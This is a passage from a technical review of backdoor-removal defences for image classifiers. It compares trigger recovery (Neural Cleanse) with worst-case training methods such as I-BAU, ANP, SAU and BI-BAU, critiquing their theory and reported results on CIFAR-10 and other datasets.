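Zeng and colleagues argue that recovering a trigger and then unlearning it is a special case of their minimax problem. In Neural Cleanse, searching for the trigger corresponds to the inner problem and unlearning it to the outer one. They say such methods differ from theirs only in solving the two problems separately.

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU have the same overall structure, but their searches have different objectives. Neural Cleanse fixes a label and looks for the smallest mask that makes the model assign that label to every image. I-BAU fixes a maximum trigger size and looks for the trigger that produces the largest loss, whichever wrong labels result. Neural Cleanse also replaces pixels, whereas I-BAU adds to them. No settings of the minimax formula reproduce Neural Cleanse, so calling it a "special case" is best read as a claim about the order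 of the steps.

The similarity is also a reason not to separate the two routes sharply. I-BAU's inner problem is itself a search for a trigger and, like trigger recovery, relies on the clean set and the model's weights. Worst-case training must therefore differ in how the defender uses the result. The difference could be that the defender repeats the search, that the result need not match the attacker's trigger, or that the weight update takes the search into account.

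Both approaches can search for triggers once or repeatedly, so repetition explains less of the difference between them than one might expect. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ran their recovery methods for several rounds. Zeng and colleagues report that a single round of I-BAU, which searches the poisoned model once as a recovery pipeline does, was enough for most attacks with one trigger and one target. Repetition matters more when there are many triggers. On a CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers for seven labels, I-BAU took more than 200 rounds. The two Trojan Attack triggers were easier to unlearn than the others. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having optimised them, which also makes them easy for a search to find.

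Not having to match the trigger seems more important. A recovery pipeline usually settles on a target label and a pattern before it changes any weights, and a mistake in either carries over into the repair. In worst-case training, a poorly chosen perturbation affects one round, and the next search starts from the updated model. In the three-weight example, a perturbation that matches no trigger still weakens several of them.

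Sun and colleagues found that repairing a model with a single universal perturbation worked much less well than repairing it with the recovered trigger, so a damaging perturbation is not always useful for repair. A defender who doesn't recover the trigger also gives up the benefits of having it.

The remaining difference is joint optimisation, which is the part of I-BAU that Zeng and colleagues present as new.

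### Why simple alternation was unstable

The obvious way to solve the minimax problem is to copy adversarial training. The defender alternates between finding the worst universal perturbation for the current weights and updating the weights against it. Zeng and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. The ASR differed widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically.

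One of the two reasons they give is the algorithm they chose to find the perturbation, a widely used method from 2017. It goes through the images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the total, and shrinks the total back to the budget. The additions can cancel one another, so the sum may fool fewer images than its parts did. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that this procedure isn't guaranteed to converge.

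The other reason concerns the weight update. Adversarial training usually relies on Danskin's theorem, which states that

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le C_\delta} H(\delta,\theta)=\nabla_\theta H(\delta^*,\theta),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that attains the maximum. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but according to the theorem the defender can ignore this and treat $\delta^*$ as fixed. The reason is that at a maximum, a small shift in the perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss. If the search stops short of the maximum, the argument fails, and a search on a deep network nearly always does.

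Zeng and colleagues are too strict when they add that the theorem holds only for convex losses, which would rule out deep networks. The version in *TEAM* (2020) covers continuously differentiable functions, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the inexact search as the only reason the theorem does not strictly apply. The 2019 paper also reports that adversarial training still gives good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. The inexact search therefore can't fully explain the erratic runs.

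Results on universal perturbations suggest that the 2017 algorithm was a large part of the problem. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a more direct search, which takes gradient steps to raise the average loss over many images and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each step. Shafahi and colleagues solved the same minimax problem by alternating one step on the weights with one on the shared perturbation for each batch of images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 91.8% accuracy under universal perturbations, against 9.2% for an ordinary one, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 95.2% to 93.5%.

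Those were networks without backdoors, trained for 80,000 steps on the full training data. A defender with a few thousand clean images and a poisoned model has much less room for error, so stable training on clean networks doesn't prove that plain alternation would remove a backdoor. But Zeng and colleagues changed both the search and the weight update when they moved from the naive method to I-BAU, so their comparison can't show how much each change contributed to I-BAU's quick and smoother drop in ASR. The missing test would combine I-BAU's search with the ordinary weight update.

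### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU changes the weight update so that it allows for an unfinished search. Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the search returns for the weights $\theta$, whether or not it is the worst one, and let $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$ be the loss there. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)}_{\text{indirect}} .$$

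The direct gradient measures how the loss changes with the weights when the perturbation is held fixed. Ordinary adversarial training uses only this term. The indirect term is the product of two factors. The first, $\nabla_\delta H$, measures how the loss changes with the perturbation, and it is zero if the search has reached a point where the loss is flat. The second, the response Jacobian $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, measures how each pixel of the perturbation would move if each weight changed slightly. The sum of the direct and indirect terms is called a hypergradient, which is the gradient of an outer problem whose value depends on the solution of an inner one.

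The response Jacobian is the difficult part, because the search is a long computation with no simple formula for its result. Zeng and colleagues use the implicit function theorem. If the loss is flat at $\delta(\theta)$, then the perturbation has to move with the weights in whatever way keeps the loss flat there, which gives

$$\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H .$$

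The matrix $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the perturbation $\delta$, and $\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$ describes how the gradient with respect to $\delta$ changes as the weights $\theta$ change.

Computing the full Jacobian is impractical. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 entries and a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.7 million weights, so the Jacobian would have roughly 36 billion entries. But the update requires only the Jacobian's product with $\nabla_\delta H$. An iterative solver can approximate that product by repeatedly correcting an initial guess, without writing out the matrices.

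One round of I-BAU then goes as follows:

1. Set the perturbation to zero.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images, within the budget.
3. Run the solver for a few rounds (five in Zeng and colleagues' experiments) to approximate the indirect term.
4. Add the direct and indirect terms and update the weights.

The method needs only the search's final perturbation, not the steps that led to it. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with differentiating through every search step, which normally requires storing them all. Zeng and colleagues estimate that I-BAU's extra computation takes at most about twice the memory of an ordinary gradient.

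The formula is exact only where the loss is flat, and there $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, so the indirect term vanishes. Where the indirect term is not zero, the formula is an approximation. Zeng and colleagues justify the approximation by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate fairly inaccurate second derivatives.

There is another way to see what the approximation does. Putting the formula for the Jacobian into the indirect term gives $\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}H\,s$, with

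$$s=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla_\delta H .$$

This $s$ is the step that Newton's method, which uses the loss's curvature, would take from the current perturbation towards a point where the loss is flat. Multiplying it by $\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}H$ gives the approximate change in the direct gradient if the perturbation took that step. So, to a first approximation, I-BAU updates the weights as if the search had gone one Newton step further.

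This correction is sensible when the perturbation is close to a maximum of the loss. Where the loss curves upwards, a Newton step moves towards a minimum, so the correction describes a weaker perturbation. In the three-weight model, the loss curves upwards in $\delta$, the worst perturbation always lies at the edge of the budget, and $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ has no inverse. A defender could instead compute the worst perturbation in that model and use the direct gradient, as Danskin's theorem allows.

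Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, derive the same two terms for ordinary adversarial training, with a separate perturbation for each image. They point out that standard methods for bi-level optimisation, where one optimisation problem sits inside another, don't apply directly because the inner problem has a budget and is not convex. They replace the inner problem with a smoother one whose solution they can write down, and derive the indirect term from that solution.

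Zhang and colleagues' method clearly improved on fast adversarial training, which takes one search step per update and ignores the indirect term. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two attack budgets, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 44.2% to 68.2% and accuracy under attack from 21.8% to 27.7%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on unaltered images was 0.25 points, compared with 7.27 for fast adversarial training. This is decent evidence that including the indirect term helps when the search is short, as it is in I-BAU, but it isn't a clean test because Zhang and colleagues also changed the search.

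### What the theory guarantees

Zeng and colleagues prove one theorem about the accuracy of the hypergradient and two about how well the repair carries over to new images. The first is a bound on the difference between the approximate hypergradient $\nabla\tilde\psi$ and the exact one:

$$\big\|\nabla\tilde\psi-\nabla\psi\big\|\le\Big(c_1+c_2\,\frac{1-q^{t}}{1-q}\Big)\rho(t)+c_3\,q^{t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of inner steps, $\rho(t)$ is a bound on the search's remaining distance from its solution, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on how smooth the loss is. The number $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Both parts of the bound shrink to zero as $t$ grows. If $\kappa$ is 10, then $q$ is about 0.82, and $q^t$ falls to 0.37 after five steps and 0.02 after twenty.

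The bound comes from Grazzi and colleagues, who studied inner problems whose updates form a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two starting points closer together. Minimising a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) function meets that condition. Such a function has a single lowest point, and *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that this uniqueness allows an implicit gradient for the outer problem.

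Zeng and colleagues also assume that $H$ is strongly convex in $\delta$, but their inner problem maximises it. A strongly convex function has no interior maximum, so the search runs to the edge of the budget, where the formula for the response Jacobian doesn't hold. The argument works if one instead assumes that $H$ is strongly concave, with a single peak. This looks like a repairable slip, but the repaired assumption is still unrealistic, because the loss of a deep network isn't concave and a model with two separate triggers would normally have at least two peaks. Zeng and colleagues say their algorithm doesn't need a convex loss, which is true of running it, but their proof that the gradient is accurate does need an assumption about curvature.

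Even where the assumption holds, the theorem is about the accuracy of one update and does not show that repeated updates remove the backdoor.

The generalisation theorems address a different worry, that the model might withstand a trigger on the clean set and still fail on new images. For a linear model, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the choice of clean set, the chance that a new image with the perturbation gets a wrong label is at most

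$$\hat R_\gamma(\theta)+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C_\delta)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}} .$$

$\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of perturbed clean images that the model gets wrong or gets right by no more than a small margin $\gamma$. $C_\theta$ limits the size of the weights, and $\chi$ limits the size of the images. The bound tightens as the clean set grows. It also improves on a comparable bound for ordinary adversarial training, whose second term has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ (about 55 for CIFAR-10), where $d$ is the number of input values. The factor is absent here because all images share one perturbation, which gives the model far less to learn than a separate perturbation for each image.

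The bound's actual values are less reassuring than the comparison. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 5 percentage points for 5,000 clean images and 37 for 100. The middle term can be much larger. CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 55, so with a budget of 10, weights of length 1 and 5,000 images, the middle term is about 1.85. The bound then rules nothing out, because a probability can't exceed 1.

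The theorem for neural networks doesn't assume convexity. Its proof treats the shared perturbation as a few additional weights in the first layer and applies an existing bound for ordinary networks. The resulting bound grows with the product of the layers' sizes, which tends to be very large in deep networks. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it indicates a harder problem than ordinary training.

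Their experiments support generalisation better than the theorems do. They repaired a ResNet-18 with a Trojan Attack backdoor, applied the attacker's real trigger, and compared the error on the images used for the repair with the error on new ones. The gap was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. They also compared three network designs and found a smaller gap in wider networks, which they regard as agreeing with the theorem. However, the width term makes the bound larger, and the three designs differ in much more than width, so this second experiment is little evidence for or against the theory.

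Both generalisation bounds cover only perturbations that the defender adds to the image within the budget. WaNet's warp isn't one of these perturbations, so a model could satisfy the bounds with a very low error and still contain a WaNet backdoor. Zeng and colleagues found in an experiment that I-BAU removed WaNet, but their theory doesn't explain why.

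## Which perturbations the worst case should range over

The main objection to worst-case training has two parts, both concerning the set of perturbations it searches. The attacker's trigger may lie outside that set, as WaNet illustrates. The set can also contain changes that fool the network for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. If one of those does more damage than the trigger, the search will tend to find it instead, and the defender will repair a weakness that ordinary networks also have.

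I-BAU's budget is large enough to include perturbations that break an honestly trained classifier. Shafahi and colleagues broke one by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, as in I-BAU, such a perturbation has a length of at most about 1.7, while Zeng and colleagues allow a length of 10.

I-BAU's search should reach the trigger first if the trigger raises the loss more efficiently than any other perturbation, which is plausible when the trigger is strong and simple. But the universal perturbation that Sun and colleagues computed for CLIP made the model assign the attacker's label to images without giving them the features of triggered images. Training against such a perturbation may therefore leave the trigger working.

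### Triggers that a fixed pattern can't describe

I-BAU's formula adds the same $\delta$ to every image, so Zeng and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test four attacks that don't fit the formula.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic replacement | 83.82% | 82.12% | 100% | 0% |
| WaNet | 94.36% | 92.86% | 99.62% | 10.80% |
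| Input-Aware | 87.28% | 86.46% | 99.20% | 9.58% |
| Hidden trigger | 73.41% | 84.58% | 89.00% | 11.10% |

Two of these results have little bearing on the objection. In semantic replacement, the attacker swaps the whole photograph for the same Hello Kitty picture every time and labels it class 0. There is only one triggered input, so the ASR must be 0% or 100%, and the picture has no correct label among the ten classes. The result means that the model stopped assigning this picture to class 0. The hidden-trigger attack disguises the poisoned training images with unusual noise, but at test time the attacker still patches a fixed trigger onto the image, and this trigger is close to what I-BAU searches for. The original attack also worked on only 18.30% of images, so Zeng and colleagues had to strengthen it, which explains the low starting accuracy.

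WaNet and Input-Aware are real tests, and I-BAU passed both. Zhu and colleagues later reran it on three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they also got low attack success rates (ASR), 2.80% for WaNet and 4.30% for Input-Aware. On Tiny-ImageNet and GTSRB, the ASR fell to 1.20% and 14.01% for Input-Aware but stayed at 78.70% and 66.98% for WaNet.

The same reruns suggest that whether a trigger is additive does not explain when I-BAU succeeds. Blended's faint overlay is nearly an additive trigger, yet I-BAU left its ASR at 46.40% on CIFAR-10, 74.50% on Tiny-ImageNet and 68.48% on GTSRB. Zeng and colleagues had reported 12.96% for this attack on CIFAR-10 and 5.01% on GTSRB. The two groups used different networks, and Zhu and colleagues may have tuned I-BAU less well because it competed with their own method. I-BAU does seem to need tuning, since the successful WaNet run used a learning rate of 0.0001, compared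 with 0.1 in the main experiments.

Training against a fixed pattern can plausibly help against a warp because the two can share internal features. The network detects the warp through features that the final layers use as evidence for the target label. If some fixed pattern excites those same features, it is an alternative trigger, and training against it weakens the link from the features to the label. The warp then loses its effect even though the search never represented it. Something similar would happen in the three-weight model from the previous section if the attacker used $(0,1,0)$ on some inputs and $(0,0,1)$ on others. No single $\delta$ equals both, but training against the worst perturbation still shrinks both weights.

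This fails if no fixed pattern activates the features that matter. A warp detector, for example, might respond to how an edge bends relative to the rest of the object, which a pattern that ignores the image's content may imitate poorly. It also fails if an ordinary weakness within the budget does more damage than the backdoor. Sun and colleagues' results on WaNet fit this second possibility, because their universal perturbation pushed images towards a non-target class almost as strongly as towards the target. Nobody seems to have measured which of the two explains I-BAU's failures on the larger datasets.

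### Perturbing neurons instead of pixels

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturb the network instead of the image. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), does not require guessing the trigger's form, because patches, warps and patterns that change with every image all have to act through the network's neurons.

A neuron takes the outputs $\mathbf h$ of the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights $\mathbf w$, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$. ANP scales the weights by $1+\delta$ and the bias by $1+\xi$, so the neuron's output becomes

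$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h+(1+\xi)\,b\big).$$

The inner problem chooses one $\delta$ and one $\xi$ for each of the $n$ neurons so as to raise the average loss on clean images:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta,\,\boldsymbol\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\boldsymbol\delta)\odot\mathbf w,\ (1+\boldsymbol\xi)\odot\mathbf b\big).$$

The budget $\epsilon$ now limits the relative change to each neuron.

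This search can find a backdoor because the neurons that carry it are nearly inactive on clean images, and a small change can activate them. Suppose a neuron's weights contribute 0.3 on a clean image and its bias is $-0.3$. The total is 0, so the neuron outputs 0 under the common choice of $\sigma$ that replaces negative numbers with zero. With a budget of 0.4, the search can raise the weights' contribution to 0.42 and shrink the bias to $-0.18$. The neuron now outputs 0.24 without any trigger, and if the later layers turn that output into a higher score for the target label, clean images start to get that label.

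Wu and Wang ran this search on three CIFAR-10 classifiers: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. Both backdoors targeted class 0. At every budget, the backdoored models made more errors than the clean one, and most of their wrong answers were class 0. This is stronger evidence that the worst case and the backdoor coincide than any available for the pixel search, and it includes an attack whose trigger differs from image to image. But the clean model also made many errors, mostly by predicting a single wrong class (class 3 in their example), so a concentration of errors in one class doesn't prove tampering.

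To repair the model, ANP removes the sensitive neurons. It gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and looks for the masks that minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{clean}}(m)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{worst}}(m).$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the masked network's loss on clean images, and $L_{\text{worst}}$ is its loss on the same images after the search has perturbed the neurons within the budget. Minimising both terms keeps the masked network accurate with and without the perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. For each batch of images, the algorithm starts from random perturbations, takes one step that increases the loss, and then updates the masks. At the end it zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and restores the other neurons in full. Many networks rescale each neuron's output with batch normalisation, which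 would cancel the perturbation, so in those networks ANP perturbs and masks the batch normalisation parameters instead.

The defender adjusts only the masks. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons against some 11 million weights, which is why Wu and Wang could work with 500 clean images. Over six attack settings on CIFAR-10, ANP cut the average ASR from about 98% to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 points. An ASR this far below 10% is possible if the count leaves out images that already belong to the target class, as theirs probably does. Ordinary training on the same 500 images, at a high enough learning rate, also cut the average ASR to about 3%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points, so ANP's advantage over this baseline was mostly in accuracy.

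ANP makes an assumption about the network instead of the trigger, which is that some neurons serve mainly the backdoor. Entangled attacks break this assumption, so deleting the neurons that respond to the trigger also damages the normal task. Zhu and colleagues say this is why pruning methods do badly on attacks such as SIG and Narcissus, which poison only images that already have the target label.

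### Mistakes that two models share

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), published by Wei, Zhang, Zha and Wu in 2023, goes back to perturbing images but accepts only some of the resulting mistakes. It keeps an untouched copy of the suspect model, $f_b$, next to the model under repair, $f_\theta$. A perturbed image $\tilde x$ with correct label $y$ counts only if

$$f_b(\tilde x)=f_\theta(\tilde x)\ne y,$$

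so that both models make the same mistake. The inner search therefore has to raise the error and keep the two models in agreement, and the outer step trains $f_\theta$ to stop making the shared mistake.

A triggered image satisfies this condition for as long as the backdoor survives, because both the suspect model and the model under repair, $f_\theta$, give it the target label. A mistake that only $f_\theta$ makes is a weakness that the repair introduced, so the defender has no reason to treat it as part of the backdoor.

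SAU's condition that both models make the same mistake excludes nothing at the start of the repair, because the two models are identical and share every mistake, including those any clean network would make. It begins to exclude perturbations only once the models have diverged, and even then it admits ordinary weaknesses that survive in both. Unlike I-BAU, SAU does not require one perturbation to work on every image. This suits Input-Aware triggers, but the requirement kept many ordinary adversarial examples out of I-BAU's search. In reruns by Zhu and colleagues, SAU cut WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) to 20.70% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 65.20% for ANP and 78.70% for I-BAU. On GTSRB, both SAU and ANP reduced it to zero.

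### Steering perturbations towards the backdoor

Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), the method Zhu and colleagues propose, starts by describing what a finished repair would look like. The description borrows from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. It treats the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning as three tasks learned in that order. Forgetting is usually the problem in continual learning, but here the defender wants the model to forget the backdoor and nothing else.

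Assuming that the model learns the clean task before the backdoor is a simplification. In real poisoning, it learns both at once and usually picks up the backdoor within a few passes through the data. Zhu and colleagues trained a model in each order and got about the same clean accuracy and attack success rate as with ordinary poisoning. But they tested only BadNets, a crude trigger that is easy to separate from the clean task, and the simplification is most doubtful for entangled attacks.

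Let $f_c$ be the model after the clean task, $f_b$ the model after the backdoor and $f_u$ the model after unlearning. The unlearning is complete if

$$f_u(x)=f_c(x)\quad\text{for all clean images and all triggered images.}$$

This requires more than a low attack success rate (ASR). A repaired model that classified every stop sign with a yellow square as "yield" would have an ASR of zero, but the clean model would classify those signs as "stop".

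The definition also omits triggers other than the attacker's own. In the three-weight model, recovering and unlearning the attacker's trigger once changed the poisoned weights $(1,2,1.5)$ to $(1,0,1.5)$, whereas a clean model has $(1,0,0)$. The repaired model gives the same scores as the clean model on clean inputs and on inputs with the attacker's trigger, so its unlearning is complete by the definition, but the alternative trigger $(0,0,1)$ still works on it.

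The condition that Zhu and colleagues derive from the definition is stricter than the definition itself. They treat the network as linear in its weights, which is a fair approximation for very wide networks and small updates. The change in the output for an input $x$ is then the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ multiplied by the change in the weights. If $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ are the weights after each task, complete unlearning requires

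$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_u-\theta_b)+(\theta_b-\theta_c)\big]=0$$

for clean and triggered inputs alike. On clean inputs they assume that the backdoor changed nothing, so $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot(\theta_b-\theta_c)$ is already zero, and the unlearning update must leave the outputs on clean inputs unchanged too. On triggered inputs, they make the bracket itself zero, which gives

$$\theta_u-\theta_b=-(\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

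The unlearning update should point in the opposite direction to the update that planted the backdoor, and be orthogonal to the update from learning the normal task.

Zhu and colleagues call this a necessary condition, which is too strong. The equation only requires that the bracket have no effect on the outputs for triggered inputs. The repaired weights $(1,0,1.5)$ satisfy it with an update of $(0,-2,0)$, whereas exact reversal would be $(0,-2,-1.5)$. Exact reversal is still the better target for the defender, because it also removes the third weight and, with it, the alternative trigger.

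It also indicates which perturbations are useful. I-BAU's worst perturbation in that model was roughly $(0.19,0.37,0.28)$, and its first entry acts through the weight the model needs. The direction of the backdoor alone is $(0,2,1.5)$, which gives $(0,0.4,0.3)$ when scaled to the same length of 0.5. This perturbation exploits only the backdoor. It raises the poisoned model's score by 1.25, compared with 1.35 for I-BAU's perturbation, which is still enough to cause an error, and it leaves the clean model's score unchanged.

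A defender doesn't have $\theta_c$ and can't compute this direction, so BI-BAU approximates it with extra terms in the inner objective. When the target label is unknown, the search for a perturbed image $\tilde x$ maximises

$$L\big(f_b(\tilde x),y\big)-\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{kd}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{prior}} .$$

The first term is large when the suspect model misclassifies the image. It is always computed on the original suspect model, whereas I-BAU attacks the model as updated so far. If the defender knows the target label, the term is instead large when the suspect model gives the image that label.

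The term $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ protects the meaning of the image. With the settings in the experiments, it is

$$\ell_{\text{kd}}=0.2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_b(x)\big)+0.8\,L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities that the model under repair and the suspect model assign to the classes, and KL measures how far two such lists of probabilities lie apart. Subtracting $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ favours images that the model under repair still classifies much as the suspect model classifies the unaltered photograph. The model under repair stands in here for the missing clean model.

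The last term pushes the image's features towards the backdoor:

$$\ell_{\text{prior}}=\big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\ w_b-w\big\rangle-\cos\!\big(\beta+k\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ are the features that enter the network's final layer, and $w_b$ and $w$ are that layer's weights in the suspect model and in the model under repair. The difference between the weights is what the repair has removed so far, and it serves as an estimate of the backdoor's direction. The angle $\beta$ is between the change in the features and the original features, and $k$ biases the search toward a particular angle. With $k=1$ that angle is 90 degrees, where the perturbation adds new features and leaves the image's own features intact. With $k=0$ it is 180 degrees, where the perturbation directly opposes the image's own features.

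Both stand-ins are poor at first because the model under repair starts as a copy of the suspect model. The reward for fooling one largely cancels against the penalty for fooling the other, and $w_b-w$ is zero. SAU and BI-BAU can therefore distinguish the backdoor from other weaknesses only after some repair.

The outer step trains the model to classify clean and perturbed images correctly and adds two penalties on the weights. One discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. The other encourages the weights that matter for perturbed images to move away from their poisoned values, so that the model leaves the backdoor's region. Zhu and colleagues allow perturbations of up to 25 of 255 levels per pixel, three times what Shafahi and colleagues needed to break a network without a backdoor. Many of the allowed perturbations therefore exploit ordinary weaknesses rather than the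 backdoor, and BI-BAU depends on the two penalties to keep the search away from them.

### Accuracy or assumptions

Zhu and colleagues came close to measuring how much this steering matters. On four CIFAR-10 attacks, they compared plain adversarial training with versions that added some or all of BI-BAU's terms. They also tried to reactivate each backdoor by briefly training the repaired model on a few poisoned examples. Before repair, the models averaged 90.34% clean accuracy and a 99.50% attack success rate.

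| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after reactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.12% | 5.32% | 65.67% |
| With the terms that protect the clean task | 87.08% | 10.15% | 74.62% |
| With the terms that target the backdoor | 80.82% | 3.00% | 6.82% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16% | 1.60% | 5.50% |

Plain adversarial training lowered accuracy by about five points and the ASR to 5.32%, but a little poisoned data then restored most of the backdoor. Much of the training probably went toward ordinary weaknesses rather than the backdoor. Adding the terms that target the backdoor made the repair last but lowered accuracy further, and the protective terms recovered most of that further loss. Each group contains a term from the inner search and a term from the weight update, so the comparison doesn't show whether better perturbations or the changed update contributed more.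 It is still fairly good evidence that general robustness can lower the ASR without removing the backdoor.

The steering needs assumptions about the attack, though, because $k$ has to be chosen to suit it. Raising $k$ from 0 to 1 improved clean accuracy but tended to raise the ASR as well. Zhu and colleagues used $k=0.8$ for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, which imitates a reflection in glass, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and two attacks designed to blend triggered images in with clean ones. By the formula above, these values give preferred angles of 108, 144 and 162 degrees. They also changed the learning rate and one of the weight penalties for the entangled attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack they face can't match these settings to it, and should expect somewhat worse results than those reported.

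When the attacker deliberately entangles the backdoor with the normal task, even the right setting lowers clean accuracy substantially. Zhu and colleagues trained backdoored models with an extra objective that moved the features of triggered images closer to those of the target class. BI-BAU still cut the ASR to about 6%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to about 75%. No direction in the weights removes such a backdoor without disturbing the normal task, and Zhu and colleagues concede that a strong enough version might defeat the method.

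Zhu and colleagues also repaired their models with the attacker's actual triggered images, correctly labelled, which is what a perfect recovery method would provide. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this left 87.35% clean accuracy and an ASR of 0.44%, against 84.18% and 3.91% for BI-BAU without a known target label. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 47.82% to 38.67% with the real triggers and to 36.29% with BI-BAU, so most of the loss came from continued training on a small clean set rather than from not knowing the trigger. In these tests, knowing the exact trigger raised accuracy by two or three points, lowered the ASR and removed the need to guess $k$. A real recovery method would provide only part of this benefit, depending on how close its recovered trigger is to the real one.

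## The two routes compared on image classifiers

Two groups have each tested trigger-recovery methods and worst-case training on one set of poisoned classifiers, and their results conflict. I-BAU, a worst-case training method, outperformed Neural Cleanse, a trigger-recovery method, and others in the 2021 paper that introduced it, but left a higher average attack success rate than Neural Cleanse in a 2026 re-test.

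In the 2021 paper, Zeng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, a simplified VGG, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with 20% of the training images poisoned. They gave each defence 5,000 clean images from the test set and scored the repaired models on the rest. They compared I-BAU with the recovery methods Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DeepInspect.

In the re-test, Zhu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of the images for most attacks. The defender had 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set. They ran Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, which recover the trigger first, and I-BAU, SAU and their own BI-BAU, which train against the worst-case trigger.

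The two papers probably measure attack success rate (ASR) differently. On CIFAR-10, a fully repaired model would score about 10% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, but several figures from Zhu and colleagues are close to zero, probably because they left out images that already belong to the target class. Comparing methods within one paper is therefore safer.

### One trigger and one target label

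Zeng and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 attacks that each had one trigger and one target label. Before any repair, the ASR was above 98% for all of them. This is what remained afterwards:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | TABOR | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.76% | 48.50% | 8.12% | 12.30% |
| Blended | 33.96% | 52.62% | 21.26% | 12.96% |
| Invisible, few pixels changed | 8.78% | 29.10% | 8.16% | 9.54% |
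| Invisible, small total change | 8.08% | 7.82% | 11.64% | 7.48% |
| Smooth (hidden in the image's frequencies) | 46.88% | 61.82% | 45.94% | 18.30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 8.02% | 6.94% | 7.06% | 9.82% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 6.02% | 7.24% | 49.26% | 3.42% |

On BadNets, Neural Cleanse left a slightly lower attack success rate (ASR) than I-BAU, but both are about at chance, so the difference means little. Averaged over all seven attacks, Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 17.2% and I-BAU 10.5%. That gap comes entirely from Blended and Smooth, and without them the averages are 7.9% and 8.5%. Results on GTSRB were similar, with TABOR and I-BAU clearly differing only on Blended, where TABOR left 33.32% and I-BAU 5.01%.

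On CIFAR-10, I-BAU's clean accuracy falls as the repair continues, so Zeng and colleagues report its results at the point where its accuracy had dropped to about that of the most effective competing defense for the same attack. At that point, its accuracy was only 1.3 to 2.5 points below that of the unrepaired model. Matching accuracy makes the ASRs easier to compare, but a real defender couldn't choose the stopping point this way, because finding the most effective competing defense requires knowing the ASR.

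The high poisoning rate doesn't seem to have determined whether Neural Cleanse or I-BAU did better. The Trojan watermark was the only attack tested at lower poisoning rates. With 5% of the images poisoned, its success rate was 5.58% after Neural Cleanse and 9.78% after I-BAU. With 0.5% poisoned, the success rates were 12.90% and 13.08%. TABOR found no trigger at either poisoning rate.

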